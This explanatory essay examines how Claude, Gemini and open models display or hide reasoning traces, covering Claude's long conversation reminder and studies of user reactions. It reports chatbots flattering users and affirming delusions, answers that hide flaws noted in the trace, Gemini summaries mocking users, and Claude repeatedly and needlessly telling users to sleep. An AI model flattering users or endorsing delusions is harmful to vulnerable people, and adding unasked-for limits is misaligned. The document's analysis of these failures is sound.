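Someone who opens Claude's app and turns on extended thinking sees a timer and an expandable "Thinking" section above the reply. According to Anthropic's help page, this section contains a summary. The page still refers to Claude 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so details may have changed, but nothing in Anthropic's newer documents suggests that raw traces have returned. (In an earlier version of the app, users reading Claude's thinking came across instructions about signs of mental illness.)

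Products that other companies build on Claude may show a summary of its reasoning or nothing. Asking the model directly may not work either. Anthropic warns that several recent models might refuse to reveal their internal reasoning in a reply, and it has a refusal category for this called "reasoning_extraction". The rule is meant to prevent copying, and it is uncertain whether it would ever block an ordinary question such as "What did you assume about me?"

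Some developers resent this. McCanna, who uses the coding tool Claude Code, complains that he cannot read the reasoning records stored on his own computer. He can log the agent's inputs, outputs and actions, but not the reasoning behind those actions. He compares working from a summary to saving a photograph in a format that discards detail. A user who wants to know why Claude gave them a cold reply has the same problem.

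Anthropic has also introduced short progress updates, which recent Claude models can write between steps of a long task. Developers can display these while hiding the reasoning. In Anthropic's example, Claude reports that it has found why a login fails and is about to edit a file. Anthropic describes the updates as written for the person watching, though even these are shown as summaries. They avoid much of the problem, because a model writing for the user has little reason to speculate about the user's motives. But an update about a file gives users no way to discover that the model has misjudged them.

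Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still expose their full reasoning traces. When a model runs on the user's own computer, the trace is part of its output, and the user decides whether to display it. Marjanović and colleagues list Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and OpenAI's gpt-oss alongside R1 as models with open traces. OpenAI advises summarising gpt-oss's reasoning for users, but anyone who has the weights can read the original. Developers of open-weight models also have much less reason to hide traces to prevent copying, because a rival can already download the whole model. DeepSeek itself trained several smaller models to imitate R1 and released those too.

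DeepSeek's newer models still show users their reasoning. IntenseRP's *DeepSeek Behavior*, documentation for a third-party role-play tool, explains how to include DeepSeek's thinking in a reply and gives a sample containing the line "The user seems to want a casual conversation." 0dev's *Humorous Human-Like Reasoning Trace Discovered in DeepSeek Flash Model* describes a trace that a Reddit user shared in mid-2026. While working on a technical problem, the model wrote in capital letters that it finally saw the answer, then immediately corrected itself.

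## Gemini's thought summaries, which developers found rude

Until May 2025, developers could read the raw traces of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Studio, the company's website for trying out its models. Google then replaced the traces with thought summaries. It also added summaries to its API, which had returned no reasoning for some months. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* describes a "fierce backlash" from developers, who mostly wanted the raw text back. A few also noticed that the summaries could be rude about the user.

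### The capital of France

In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, Davey describes leaving the summaries on while debugging software. His usual test prompt was "What is the capital of France". One summary was headed "Here's the Answer, As You Already Know" and continued, "Seriously? That's basic geography." Another compared the question to asking what colour the sky is. When he asked how many eggs are in a dozen, the summary described the question as "incredibly basic".

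Davey found this funny, but thought no developer could show customers anything so unpredictable. He couldn't tone it down, because his system instructions (a developer's standing instructions to a model) had no effect on the summaries. The heading about already knowing the answer is an inference about the user. It happened to be right, since Davey was only running a test, but a child doing homework could have taken it as a taunt.

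Davey suspected that Google had told the summariser to write like this, because Gemini's raw reasoning didn't look that way. Another user had seen the same scorn and said it appeared only in summaries. A third claimed to have checked, using a trick that made Gemini print its thinking in the main reply. This user held constant the settings that make a model's output vary, compared the two versions and called the difference "night and day", but did not post the results. The trick also changes the prompt, so Gemini may have reasoned differently the second time, and what it printed may not have been its real trace.

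Someone who seems to be on Google's staff replied that three runs of Davey's prompt had produced nothing rude. They guessed that the thoughts depended on the task's complexity and promised to double-check. Another user replied that the rude summaries were real but infrequent, so three polite runs are weak evidence against them.

Google has both the traces and the summaries, so it could settle whether the summariser adds the contempt. It could collect both for several hundred simple questions and ask people to rate each text for contempt without telling them which kind it was. If only the summaries were contemptuous, the summariser would be the source. Outsiders could run a weaker test by summarising traces from an open model such as R1 twice, once with an instruction to be neutral and once with an instruction to sound like an expert. That would show whether such an instruction can produce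 contempt, but not whether Google had used one.

A fault reported by July 2026 suggests that Google may have done something similar. The forum thread *chat.sendMessage() keeps returning seemingly hard-coded abstract thoughts* describes newer Gemini models whose "thoughts" sometimes had nothing to do with the prompt. This often happened when the developer had set thinking to its minimum, and the same text was sometimes repeated word for word. One thought began, "Here's how I'll summarize those thoughts, channeling my expert understanding", and went on to mention "years of experience". Another began by "assuming I'm an expert in the field".

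The most likely explanation is that the summariser had received almost no reasoning to summarise and fell back on its instructions, which apparently told it to write as an expert in the first person. An expert thinking aloud about the capital of France might well sound bored. This only modestly supports Davey's theory, because Google's instructions in 2025 may have been different. A reply in the thread said that Google's team had found the fault and submitted a fix.

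### How a summariser changes a guess

Suppose the model in the resignation example had also written: "The user may not know that their contract requires notice, so I should mention it." Here are three possible summaries of that sentence, all invented:

- Faithful: "The user may not know about their notice period, so I'll mention it."
- Softened: "Adding a note about notice periods."
- Coloured: "The user clearly hasn't read their own contract, so I'll have to explain notice."

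The faithful summary keeps both the guess and the word "may". A user who knows their notice period can say so.

The softened summary describes what the model will do but omits the reason. Nobody could object to it, but the user cannot tell that the model inferred they might not understand their contract.

The coloured summary presents a possibility as a certainty. It also contains an accusation that the user did not read their contract and implies that explaining it is a chore. The summariser added all of this, but the user would blame the model for the insult, and a monitor might record contempt that was not in the model's reasoning.

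A summariser can cause these changes without anyone intending them. It has to leave out most of a long trace and can easily drop a word like "may". *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning, and that one summary covered only the closing remarks about how to format the answer.

A short trace causes the opposite problem. Naming the capital of France takes hardly any reasoning, yet one of Davey's summaries had a heading and more than 40 words. If a summariser has to write a paragraph but has only one fact to report, it may add opinions about the question to fill the space.

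The summariser can also misinterpret Gemini's reasoning. In *Massive Regression*, the longest of the forum threads about the change, one user called the summaries "often just plain wrong" and blamed a smaller model for misreading the reasoning. The raw traces were no longer visible, so this user had presumably noticed that the summaries didn't match the answers. Such a mismatch could also mean that the trace itself was a poor guide to the answer.

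Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, said in the same thread that the summary was "purely cosmetic". He meant that Google produces it afterwards, so it can't make Gemini's answers worse. But a user who reads "Seriously?" above an answer has still been insulted, and can't check the raw trace to see whether Gemini wrote anything like it.

### Developers who wanted the criticism

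Most people in the thread missed the raw traces because they had used them to find mistakes. One relied on them to "pinpoint flawed assumptions", according to *Massive Regression*. Another said the traces showed where Gemini had misunderstood the user's goal, so that the next prompt could correct it.

The mistakes that users found in the traces were often their own. A post in *Massive Regression* with 24 likes described the trace as "more honest" than the answer, because Gemini pointed out flaws in the user's work in the trace, but praised the work and avoided the problem in the answer. Someone else used the trace to find weaknesses in their own arguments that Gemini had softened in the reply. A user in *Massive Regression* said that traces very often exposed wrong assumptions Gemini had made because the user had left out crucial context, and that the final output often didn't mention this.

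*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* found that evaluation is much more common in traces than in answers, which fits these accounts. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives more direct evidence that answers can omit important information found in the trace. It tested open-weight models on questions that came with a misleading hint. When a model's trace acknowledged the hint's influence, the answer omitted it 55.4% of the time, and for two of the models the figure was above 90%. The study didn't look at criticism of users' work.

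Some readers want unflattering text, at least when they can use it. A writer can act on being told that their third paragraph contradicts their first, but not on "Seriously?" The effect of many other inferences depends on the reader. "The user doesn't seem to understand recursion" might help an experienced programmer see that their prompt was badly worded, but it might humiliate a beginner. A company that removes all such sentences to spare the beginner also removes feedback the programmer wants. One user found the summaries so "infantilizing" that they stopped using Gemini.

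The users may have trusted the traces too much. One believed they showed what Gemini "truly thinks". Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that most people can't make sense of raw traces. He also doubts that the text is a reliable guide to how a model solves a problem. In several experiments, models trained on false traces with correct results learned to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully chosen traces.

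Whether a trace reflects how Gemini reached its answer matters less for criticism than for explanations. If a trace includes the criticism that a program fails on an empty list, the programmer can test this, and the criticism is useful even if it had nothing to do with Gemini's answer. Users can also judge a guess about themselves, because they know whether they are resigning out of spite. But they can't reliably learn from the trace whether the guess changed the resignation letter.

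It is hard to say how many users want this, because the people who join a thread to complain about losing a feature are the ones who used it most. Kilpatrick said in *Massive Regression* that very few users of the Gemini app would read the thoughts, and that summaries made the app better. He gave no figure, but he may well be right about the app, even if the developers were right about AI Studio.

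Several users therefore asked for a setting that let each person choose the full reasoning, a summary or nothing. Others suggested keeping raw traces out of the API but showing them in AI Studio and the app, where Google could more easily spot someone copying them in bulk. A franker final answer would also have met some of the demand, since users who valued the trace for its criticism had turned to it because the answer flattered them.

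In an early reply in *Massive Regression*, Google conceded that the summaries lacked the "depth and nuance" developers needed. A product manager for the Gemini API later wrote that teams had to weigh "a lot of pros and cons", without listing them, and promised more notice of future changes. Kilpatrick went furthest, accepting that raw thoughts had clear value for developers and saying that restoring them to AI Studio was "something we can explore".

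None of these three replies mentioned copying or the tone of the summaries. Many users suspected that copying was the real reason, and OpenAI had partly admitted to the same motive when it hid o1's reasoning. Kambhampati also pointed to copying in his comments to VentureBeat.

### Leaked reasoning and a "jealous" Gemini

Hidden reasoning sometimes reached users by accident. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes outputs its internal thought process*, developers who had not asked for thoughts reported finding what looked like reasoning in the final answer. One said customers had received it. Someone suggested telling the model to leave its thoughts out.

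Another team was building an app in which people chat with a fictional character. According to *Gemini 2.5 Pro Exposing "Silent Thought" Process in Long Context Conversations*, the "silent thought" began leaking just before the character's replies as a conversation approached 150 turns. Users who chatted that long were the app's most devoted, and perhaps the ones who would least like to read a model's notes about them. The team didn't say whether the leaked text contained such notes.

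*Gemini 3 Flash Preview* describes one such leak, in which a piece of reasoning arrived without its label, so the developer's program treated it as the answer. In February 2026, Carlos01 reported a stranger case in *Gemini 3.1 Pro leaking raw _thought blocks*. He had asked a routine programming question, and the model printed its deliberations about whether to open his files, then repeated phrases such as "Done" and "End thought" for hundreds of lines. Even a company that hides its traces can show one to a customer by mistake, unsummarised.

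Gemini's displayed thoughts also drew attention on Reddit after a user showed it another model's analysis of some code. The thoughts sounded jealous and included insults, self-doubt and a plan for revenge. CryptoSlate's *This viral “Gemini meltdown” reveals a specific illusion in AI code* describes an attempt to get a similar reaction. The writer asked Gemini whether language models are themselves being abused, had ChatGPT write a harsh critique of the answer, and gave the critique to Gemini. This time the thoughts were calm. Gemini called the critique "a tough assessment" and listed what it would change.

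The writer concluded that the voice follows the framing of the prompt. The Reddit prompt seemed to set up a contest between rivals, while the critique, though harsh, read like a review meant to improve the answer. The explanation is plausible, but the test is weak because the two conversations also differed in subject, and the writer had added an instruction telling Gemini that its thinking was private. A better test would use the same critique over many runs, attributed to a rival in half of them and to an editor in the rest. It would also need the raw traces, because the jealous voice could have come from the summariser.

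If the writer is right, a user who writes angrily may get angrier guesses about themselves. This doesn't explain the scorn in Davey's summaries, because a question about the capital of France does nothing to provoke it. An instruction to sound like an expert explains it better.

### What Google shows in December 2026

Google's API returns only the final answer by default, according to *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese version of its developer guide. Developers can turn on summaries, but no setting shows the raw trace, which Google, like Anthropic, sends only in encrypted form. This version of the guide covers models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 probably works the same way.

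Simple requests may now produce no summary, because the model does too little reasoning to summarise. Developers who try Davey's simple question about France today may therefore see only the answer. Google doesn't appear to have said whether it changed the summariser's tone.

Developers still pay for the full reasoning, and Google's *Gemini thinking* still tells them to look for errors in the summaries.

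Less is known about the consumer app. Blockchain News' *Gemini transparency change sparks usability concerns* says the app keeps its detailed summaries behind a menu and that critics find this inconvenient for serious work. The article is undated and not a strong source. There is no sign that Google has restored raw traces to AI Studio.

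## Claude's long conversation reminder, which users saw in its thinking

In the second half of 2025, when Anthropic still showed most of Claude's thinking in full, some people in long chats opened it and found instructions for Claude to avoid flattery, look for flaws in their ideas and watch for signs of mania or psychosis. Anthropic had attached these instructions to the end of the users' messages without showing them in the chat window.

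### How the reminder worked

Every conversation in Claude's apps begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. Anthropic's *Prompt di sistema di Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), an Italian documentation page, reproduces the English prompt of 5 August 2025. In it, Anthropic tells Claude never to open a reply by calling an idea good or fascinating, and to point out flaws in dubious theories instead of validating them. If Claude notices signs that someone "may unknowingly be experiencing" mania, psychosis, dissociation or a loss of attachment with reality, it should avoid reinforcing their beliefs and share its concerns openly. It should also watch for "escalating detachment from reality" in conversations that start out harmless.

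The prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the October 2025 version of Anthropic's *System prompts*, says that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations". Anthropic may therefore add reminders to the end of the person's message, inside tags that label them as a long conversation reminder. Claude should follow them if they are relevant and otherwise continue as normal.

Anthropic's prompt pages give the reminder's name and purpose but not its text. The best evidence for the wording is Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem*, an essay for a design magazine. He quotes four passages that appeared in Claude's thinking. All four match the Opus 4.1 prompt word for word, so the reminder seems to have largely repeated rules that had applied since the first message.

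The reminder's design made it likely to appear in Claude's thinking. Reasoning traces often begin by restating the user's message, and the reminder added several paragraphs of rules to that message. Claude also had to decide whether the rules were relevant, which meant considering whether the user showed signs of mental illness, so it had reason to write about psychosis even when the user was plainly well.

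It is unclear when the reminder began. The August prompt doesn't mention it, but by early September users were complaining about Claude's behaviour in long chats. The prompt for Sonnet 4.5, which was released on 29 September, does mention it.

Anthropic has since softened the main prompt. *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) shows that by 24 November 2025 Anthropic had removed the line about escalating detachment. Anthropic now told Claude to watch for mental health issues that became clear as a conversation developed, and to avoid condescending assumptions about people's abilities or judgement. It added that reasonable disagreements with Claude "should not be considered detachment from reality". The April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, keeps these rules. The newest version, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), is dated 9 November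 2026. It adds that Claude "cannot diagnose any individual" and still lists the long conversation reminder.

None of this shows what the reminder now contains. The current edition of Anthropic's *System prompts* covers only one version of the main prompt, which the company uses in some chats with web search off, so even that prompt may vary from chat to chat.

### Instruction, judgement and tone

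Suppose the person with the resignation letter keeps chatting until dawn about their manager and what to do next, and Anthropic attaches the reminder to their fortieth message. Claude might write this (invented) trace:

> There is a reminder about long conversations, with an instruction to watch for mania, psychosis or loss of attachment with reality. The user is tired and angry with their manager, but their account is consistent and their plans are realistic. I'll carry on without praising the letter again.

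The first two sentences repeat Anthropic's instruction. The company could attach the same text to any long chat, so users can't infer from its presence how Claude sees them. In the sentence about being tired and angry, Claude makes its own judgement about the user and finds no sign of illness. Claude's decision to stop praising the letter changes the tone of the answer, but it follows from a rule that applies to everyone.

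A user who skims the trace will notice the words "psychosis" and "the user", then read a reply that is less warm than the last one. They may well conclude that Claude thinks they are ill and has turned against them, although the trace supports neither conclusion.

Fitzgerald's essay draws a similar unsupported conclusion. He says users could read an instruction to treat extended engagement as inherently suspicious, but none of the passages he quotes contains it. The rule about mental illness applies only if Claude notices signs of it, and the August prompt asks Claude to remain "compassionate and helpful" while giving honest feedback. He is right that Anthropic had asked Claude to watch people who had given no cause for concern, and users could reasonably dislike that even if Claude never suspected them of anything.

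The change of tone may have been real as well. Sonnet 4.5's published prompt keeps the rule about mental illness but drops the ones about flattery and critical assessment. If the reminder still contained those, Claude would have first received them mid-conversation, after an hour of friendlier replies. Reading the reminder would also have primed users to find the next reply cold. To separate the two effects, a researcher could continue the same long chats with and without the reminder and ask people who hadn't seen it to rate the replies for warmth. No such test seems to have been published.

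### What users complained about

Fitzgerald compares seeing the reminder to hearing a restaurant manager order your waiter, over an intercom, to stop being friendly and watch you for problems. He writes that users felt watched, judged and untrusted, and that reading an instruction to look for symptoms made them doubt their own thinking. He says the reminder appeared in Claude's thinking several times while he worked on the essay, including just after discussions of how harmful it was.

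Fitzgerald calls the psychological impact "immediate and devastating" but doesn't say how many users were affected or measure the harm. He quotes one anonymous witness, who says that every recent conversation with Claude, once long enough, had turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were, which made Claude useless for "iterative alignment". That is the name of Fitzgerald's own theory of how people and AI should work together, so the witness may already have shared his views.

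Mary Vale gives a more detailed firsthand account in Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders*. Vale has a long-running relationship with Simon, a persona that she runs on Claude and other software. At about 3 a.m. one night in early September 2025, she was talking to Simon in what she describes as a vulnerable state when Claude dropped the persona, treated her attachment as a possible delusion and suggested professional help. She objected that Claude was all but diagnosing her, and wrote that "a chatbot is not your psychiatrist". The next morning she explained what the relationship meant to her, and Claude apologised profusely and agreed that it had been wrong to pathologise her.

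Vale's complaint differs from Fitzgerald's because something in Claude's answer hurt her. She says users can't see the reminder in the chat, so she must have inferred that it caused the reply. The main system prompt contained the same rule about mental illness and could have produced the same reply without the reminder.

Her account has other weaknesses. She identifies the model as Sonnet 4.5, which didn't come out until later that month. Much of the post is in Simon's voice and describes how the reminder seems from inside the model, but a language model can write a convincing description of that whether or not it is true. The apology is also poor evidence that Claude had been wrong, because chatbots tend to give in when users push back. Anthropic wrote these rules partly to stop Claude from doing so.

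Codependent AI also mentions a petition against the reminder and reports second-hand that Anthropic later toned it down. Together, these sources are good evidence that the reminder appeared in Claude's thinking and that some people hated it, but they don't show how many people saw it or whether it harmed them. The people who wrote about it were unusually invested in long conversations with Claude, so other users may have minded it less.

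### Why Anthropic wanted a check

Anthropic changed Claude's instructions in a week when newspapers were reporting that chatbots had encouraged users' false and grandiose beliefs. Slashdot's *WSJ Finds 'Dozens' of Delusional Claims from AI Chats* summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT transcripts that people had shared online. The Journal's reporters read more than 100 unusually long ones and found dozens with delusional features. In one, ChatGPT told a user that it was in contact with extraterrestrials and that the user came from a planet called Lyra.

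Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times described one case in detail in a report that the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from near Toronto, spent 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical formula he thought could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He skipped meals, stayed up late and sent warnings to government agencies.

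Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read the transcript, compares chatbots to improvising actors who keep adding to the scene. Once the story is that Brooks has made a historic discovery, telling him to get some sleep and talk to a friend would spoil the scene. He escaped by describing the whole theory to Google's Gemini in a fresh conversation. Gemini's reply put the chance that it was true at close to zero.

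Claude was no safer than ChatGPT in the reporters' test. They gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the transcript and asked each model to write the next reply. Both went along with Brooks no matter where the excerpt ended. When he wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both affirmed his supposed breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told the reporters that chatbots in long conversations can struggle to recognise that they have wandered into absurdity. She said Anthropic had introduced "a new system" to address this. She may have meant the reminder, the new prompt or something else.

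A reminder is a plausible remedy for the problem she describes, because an instruction placed next to the newest message has a better chance of interrupting the story. But the models in the reporters' test endorsed the delusion with fewer than 20 messages as context, so a conversation doesn't have to be very long to go wrong. A reminder that appears only in long chats could miss someone like Brooks on his first evening, and it could also appear unnecessarily to a programmer six hours into debugging. The test can't show whether the reminder would have helped, because the reporters used Anthropic's API, where the app's system prompt doesn't apply.

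Anthropic later published its own figures, which confirm that models have difficulty changing course partway through a conversation. It had newer Claude models continue real conversations in which older versions might have been sycophantic, or told people what they wanted to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic hadn't selected the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. In simulated conversations that the newer models handled from the start, all three scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. Better training may therefore achieve much of what the reminder was meant to do, though Anthropic's post doesn't mention the reminder.

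The danger that prompted these checks remains. CBS News describes Stanford research on 19 cases in which chatbots validated delusions and failed to push back as a person would. In Myers's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, Nick Haber, a senior author of the study, calls delusional spirals "one particularly acute consequence" of giving chatbots to the public. In April 2026, according to 404 Media, researchers in New York and London tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with a simulated delusional user and found that some responded much more safely than others. This suggests that companies can reduce the danger.

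### Running the check out of sight

Fitzgerald wants Anthropic to build such rules into training or run them on its own servers, where users never see them. Anthropic now shows users either a summary of Claude's thinking or nothing, which partly achieves this, though it made the change for other reasons.

Hiding the check would spare some people. A programmer gains nothing from reading a paragraph about psychosis, and reading it could harm someone who is already paranoid. ChatGPT once told Brooks that at least one national security agency was probably watching him. If he had then seen a hidden instruction to monitor him, he could easily have taken it as confirmation. None of the accounts describes this happening, but the risk is a serious reason not to show such text to the people the check is meant to protect.

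The main objection to an invisible check, which also applied to o1's hidden reasoning, is that the assessment still shapes the reply but the user can't correct it. If Claude wrongly decides that the person resigning at 3 a.m. is manic, it may become curt and cautious for no reason they can see. They get vaguer replies and no warning if they are manic. OpenAI's newer guidance tells its models not to decide privately what someone really wants, for much the same reason.

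Hiding the text also addresses only half of Fitzgerald's complaint, because he objects to the change in Claude's personality as well as to seeing the cause. His proposed remedies include telling users clearly what changes and why, and getting their explicit consent before it happens. Neither is possible if users don't know about the check.

Claude could follow some of the rules out of users' sight without this problem. For example, it can stop calling people's ideas fascinating without forming a view of their mental health. If it followed that rule from the first message, its tone wouldn't suddenly become colder. Some users would still dislike it. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more and found that this could "feel excessive to the user", so it reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5.

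### Saying it in the answer

Claude could instead tell the user what worries it. Anthropic's August 2025 prompt already told Claude to share its concerns "explicitly and openly", without sugar-coating them or talking down to the person. In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, a review published that week, Mowshowitz lists Claude's greater willingness to say things outright among the new prompt's benefits.

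Users can respond to a concern that a model states openly. Vale could argue with Claude the next morning because it had told her what it thought. But the open statement also upset her, at an hour when she was least able to cope with it. If models often misread users, stating every suspicion would insult many healthy people. A commenter on Slashdot predicted in August 2025 that attempts to detect delusion would produce many false alarms.

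Professionals can disagree about the same person. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chats, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". The therapist Brooks began seeing in July thought he was neither psychotic nor clinically delusional. Vasan had only the text, as Claude would have had, while the therapist met Brooks after the delusion had broken.

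Claude would do better to mention what the user has told it than to name a condition. The user can confirm, correct or explain a statement like "You've said you haven't eaten or slept since yesterday, and that worries me." "You may be experiencing mania" leaves them arguing about whether they are sane, and a person in a manic episode is unlikely to accept it.

Anthropic's newest prompt partly addresses the problem. It says Claude can't diagnose anyone, should raise its concerns kindly and can acknowledge someone's feelings without endorsing a false belief. But it also tells Claude to avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation" in its response. This probably keeps Claude from listing everything the user has said that sounded unwell, which would be humiliating. If Claude follows the instruction too strictly, though, the user learns that Claude is worried but not why. One or two specific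 observations would give them enough to reply to.

Anthropic also uses a visible check outside Claude's answers for suicide and self-harm. A small separate model scans conversations in the app, and when it detects a possible risk, the app shows a banner with helpline details. The model also responds to fiction about suicide, so novelists will see the banner too, but a phone number implies less about them than a sentence about their state of mind. The banner suits people in despair better than people with delusions. Brooks thought he had discovered something that threatened the world's security, so he would have seen no reason to call a helpline.

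On balance, it is better for Claude to tell a user openly about a concern if the signs are strong enough that a sensible friend would mention them. A weaker suspicion shouldn't change how Claude treats the user, although neither the user nor Anthropic can easily verify that it hasn't. Claude's unsummarised thinking is one of the few places where such a suspicion might show, so Anthropic has a reason to keep that text for its own monitors even when users don't see it.

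### Claude tells users to go to sleep

Vasan had also argued that chatbot companies should interrupt excessively long conversations and suggest that the user get some sleep. By May 2026 Claude was giving that advice so often that people complained. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found hundreds of reports on Reddit going back months. Claude told one person to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Another user said that Claude often suggested, at about 8:30 in the morning, that they rest and continue the next day.

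The cause is uncertain. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the behaviour a "bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. Outside experts suggested that Claude was repeating phrases from its training data, following a hidden instruction or ending conversations that had nearly reached their maximum length. The wellbeing rules in Anthropic's April 2026 prompt don't mention sleep, but they include an instruction to make sure, in ambiguous cases, that the person "is approaching things in a healthy way".

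Whatever the cause, Claude assumed that the user was up late and should stop, and it said so in its answer. Some users found this thoughtful and others found it annoying. Those who read it in the morning could see that Claude had the time wrong and correct it. If Claude had only given shorter answers without stating its guess, they would not have known that it thought they were tired.

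## Two studies of how visible thinking is received and how well models read users

Most of the reactions described so far come from people who felt strongly enough to post. Experiments can reach people who would never have posted and compare those who saw a chatbot's thinking with those who didn't. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) measured how visible thinking changes people's opinion of a chatbot. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely models' guesses about users match the users' own accounts.

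### Kind thoughts and a five-second wait

Cox and colleagues studied 234 adults in the United States using a 3 × 2 mixed design. Each participant wrote to a chatbot twice, once about a habit they wanted to improve and once about a recent situation that had stirred up a difficult feeling. Before each reply, 77 participants saw emotionally supportive thinking, 80 saw thinking that stressed expertise, and 77 saw none.

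The thinking appeared in a panel, and after five seconds the chatbot gave a short suggestion below it. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both texts, from separate prompts. For the thinking, the researchers asked for one or two first-person sentences about the chatbot's "values and intentions" that called the participant "the user". One participant wanted to drink more water and less soda. The supportive thinking included a promise to make the user feel "empowered and non-judged in their journey towards better hydration habits", and the chatbot then suggested carrying a water bottle. GPT-4o wrote the suggestions from the same instructions in all three groups, so the displayed thinking did not affect the advice, though it looked like a reasoning trace.

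After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot's empathy on ten sliders from 0 to 100, with statements such as "The chatbot sympathized with me." They also rated its warmth, competence and respect, and their wish to talk to it again, from 1 to 7. The average scores across both topics were:

| Measure | Supportive thinking | Expertise thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
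| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Overall empathy (0–100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Respect (1–7) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Wish to talk again (1–7) | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Supportive thinking raised emotional responsiveness by about 14 points over no thinking, a moderate effect of half a standard deviation. It also scored higher than expertise thinking on this measure, and higher than no thinking on overall empathy and warmth. Expertise thinking raised understanding and trust by about 10 points over no thinking. No other differences between the groups were statistically significant. With seven measures, one or two of the weaker results could be due to chance, but the emotional responsiveness result is fairly secure (p = 0.003). The effects were similar for habits and feelings.

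The increase in trust is the most important result for inferences about users. Everyone's advice was written from the same instructions, but people who saw expertise thinking felt better understood and trusted the chatbot more. A sentence or two in which the chatbot described itself as well informed was enough to produce both effects, and the same sentences could also have introduced bad advice.

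Some of the benefit may have come from the five-second pause. The control group saw no thinking panel and may not have waited, and several participants who did wait took the delay as a sign of effort. But the pause can't explain why supportive thinking scored higher than expertise thinking for emotional responsiveness, because both groups had the same pause.

People reacted very differently to the same kind of text. Many in the supportive group felt the chatbot cared, and several compared it to a friend. Others called the thinking "patronizing" or "inauthentic", and one wanted "simple direct responses, not a pop psych opinion". The soda example may help explain this, because promising not to judge someone for drinking soda implies there was something to judge. In the expertise group, one participant liked getting advice without emotional pandering, while others found the chatbot "cold" or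 "uncaring". Some people in both groups were disappointed when an ordinary suggestion followed promising thoughts.

GPT-4o wrote every thought for display, and all of them were kind or professional. None contained a guess that a participant was lazy, was exaggerating or had caused the argument they described, so the study doesn't test unflattering guesses. Its participants saw warm or confident thinking followed by a plain suggestion, whereas the user in the resignation example would see a suspicion followed by a courteous letter. The results suggest that people treat displayed thinking as evidence of how a chatbot regards them. If so, displaying a suspicion would probably make the chatbot seem colder and less trustworthy, but the experiment can't show by how much.

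### Inner feelings in six words

Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer (2025), in *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance*, had earlier tested much shorter thoughts in longer conversations. They asked 188 people to spend five to ten minutes telling a chatbot about a difficult situation with another person. With each reply, the chatbot wrote an "inner thought" of at most six words, such as "Feeling betrayed can be isolating". It wrote these thoughts for everyone, but only half of the participants saw them. The median empathy rating was 74.0 in that half and 64.5 in the other, a difference of 14.7%.

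The chatbot worked the same way for both groups, so the difference probably came from showing the thoughts. The effect was small by the usual standards. People who saw the thoughts didn't write noticeably more or longer messages, so there is no sign that they opened up more or argued with what they read.

Some of these thoughts were inferences about the user, such as "Feeling overwhelmed and in need of support". Schmidmaier and colleagues did not ask participants how they interpreted these inferences, so it is unknown whether wrong ones hurt them. They advise designers of therapeutic apps to consider showing mainly acknowledgement and validation, to avoid displaying feelings that the system has misread.

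The wording of displayed reasoning may also matter. Göldi and Rietsche (2024) ran three studies with 280 people in total for *Chatbot Agents Displaying Non-factive Reasoning Enhance Expectation Confirmation*. They found that a chatbot was more likely to meet people's expectations when it presented its reasoning as belief rather than knowledge. One of their displays, quoted by Schmidmaier and colleagues, began "I'm attempting to understand how the user is".

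This is a reason to keep words like "may" and "might" when summarising a trace. But wording that meets someone's expectations can still hurt their feelings. For example, "They might be resigning to punish their manager" is worded as a belief, but it is still insulting.

### Inferences from people's own chats

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, come closest to testing how people react to intrusive inferences. They built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history, extracts facts from the messages and draws conclusions the person never stated. From a request for help with a sick-leave email, for example, it might infer that someone feels pressure to work while ill. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 such inferences about themselves. The participants chose about half of these, and the tool selected the rest from those it classified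 as most sensitive.

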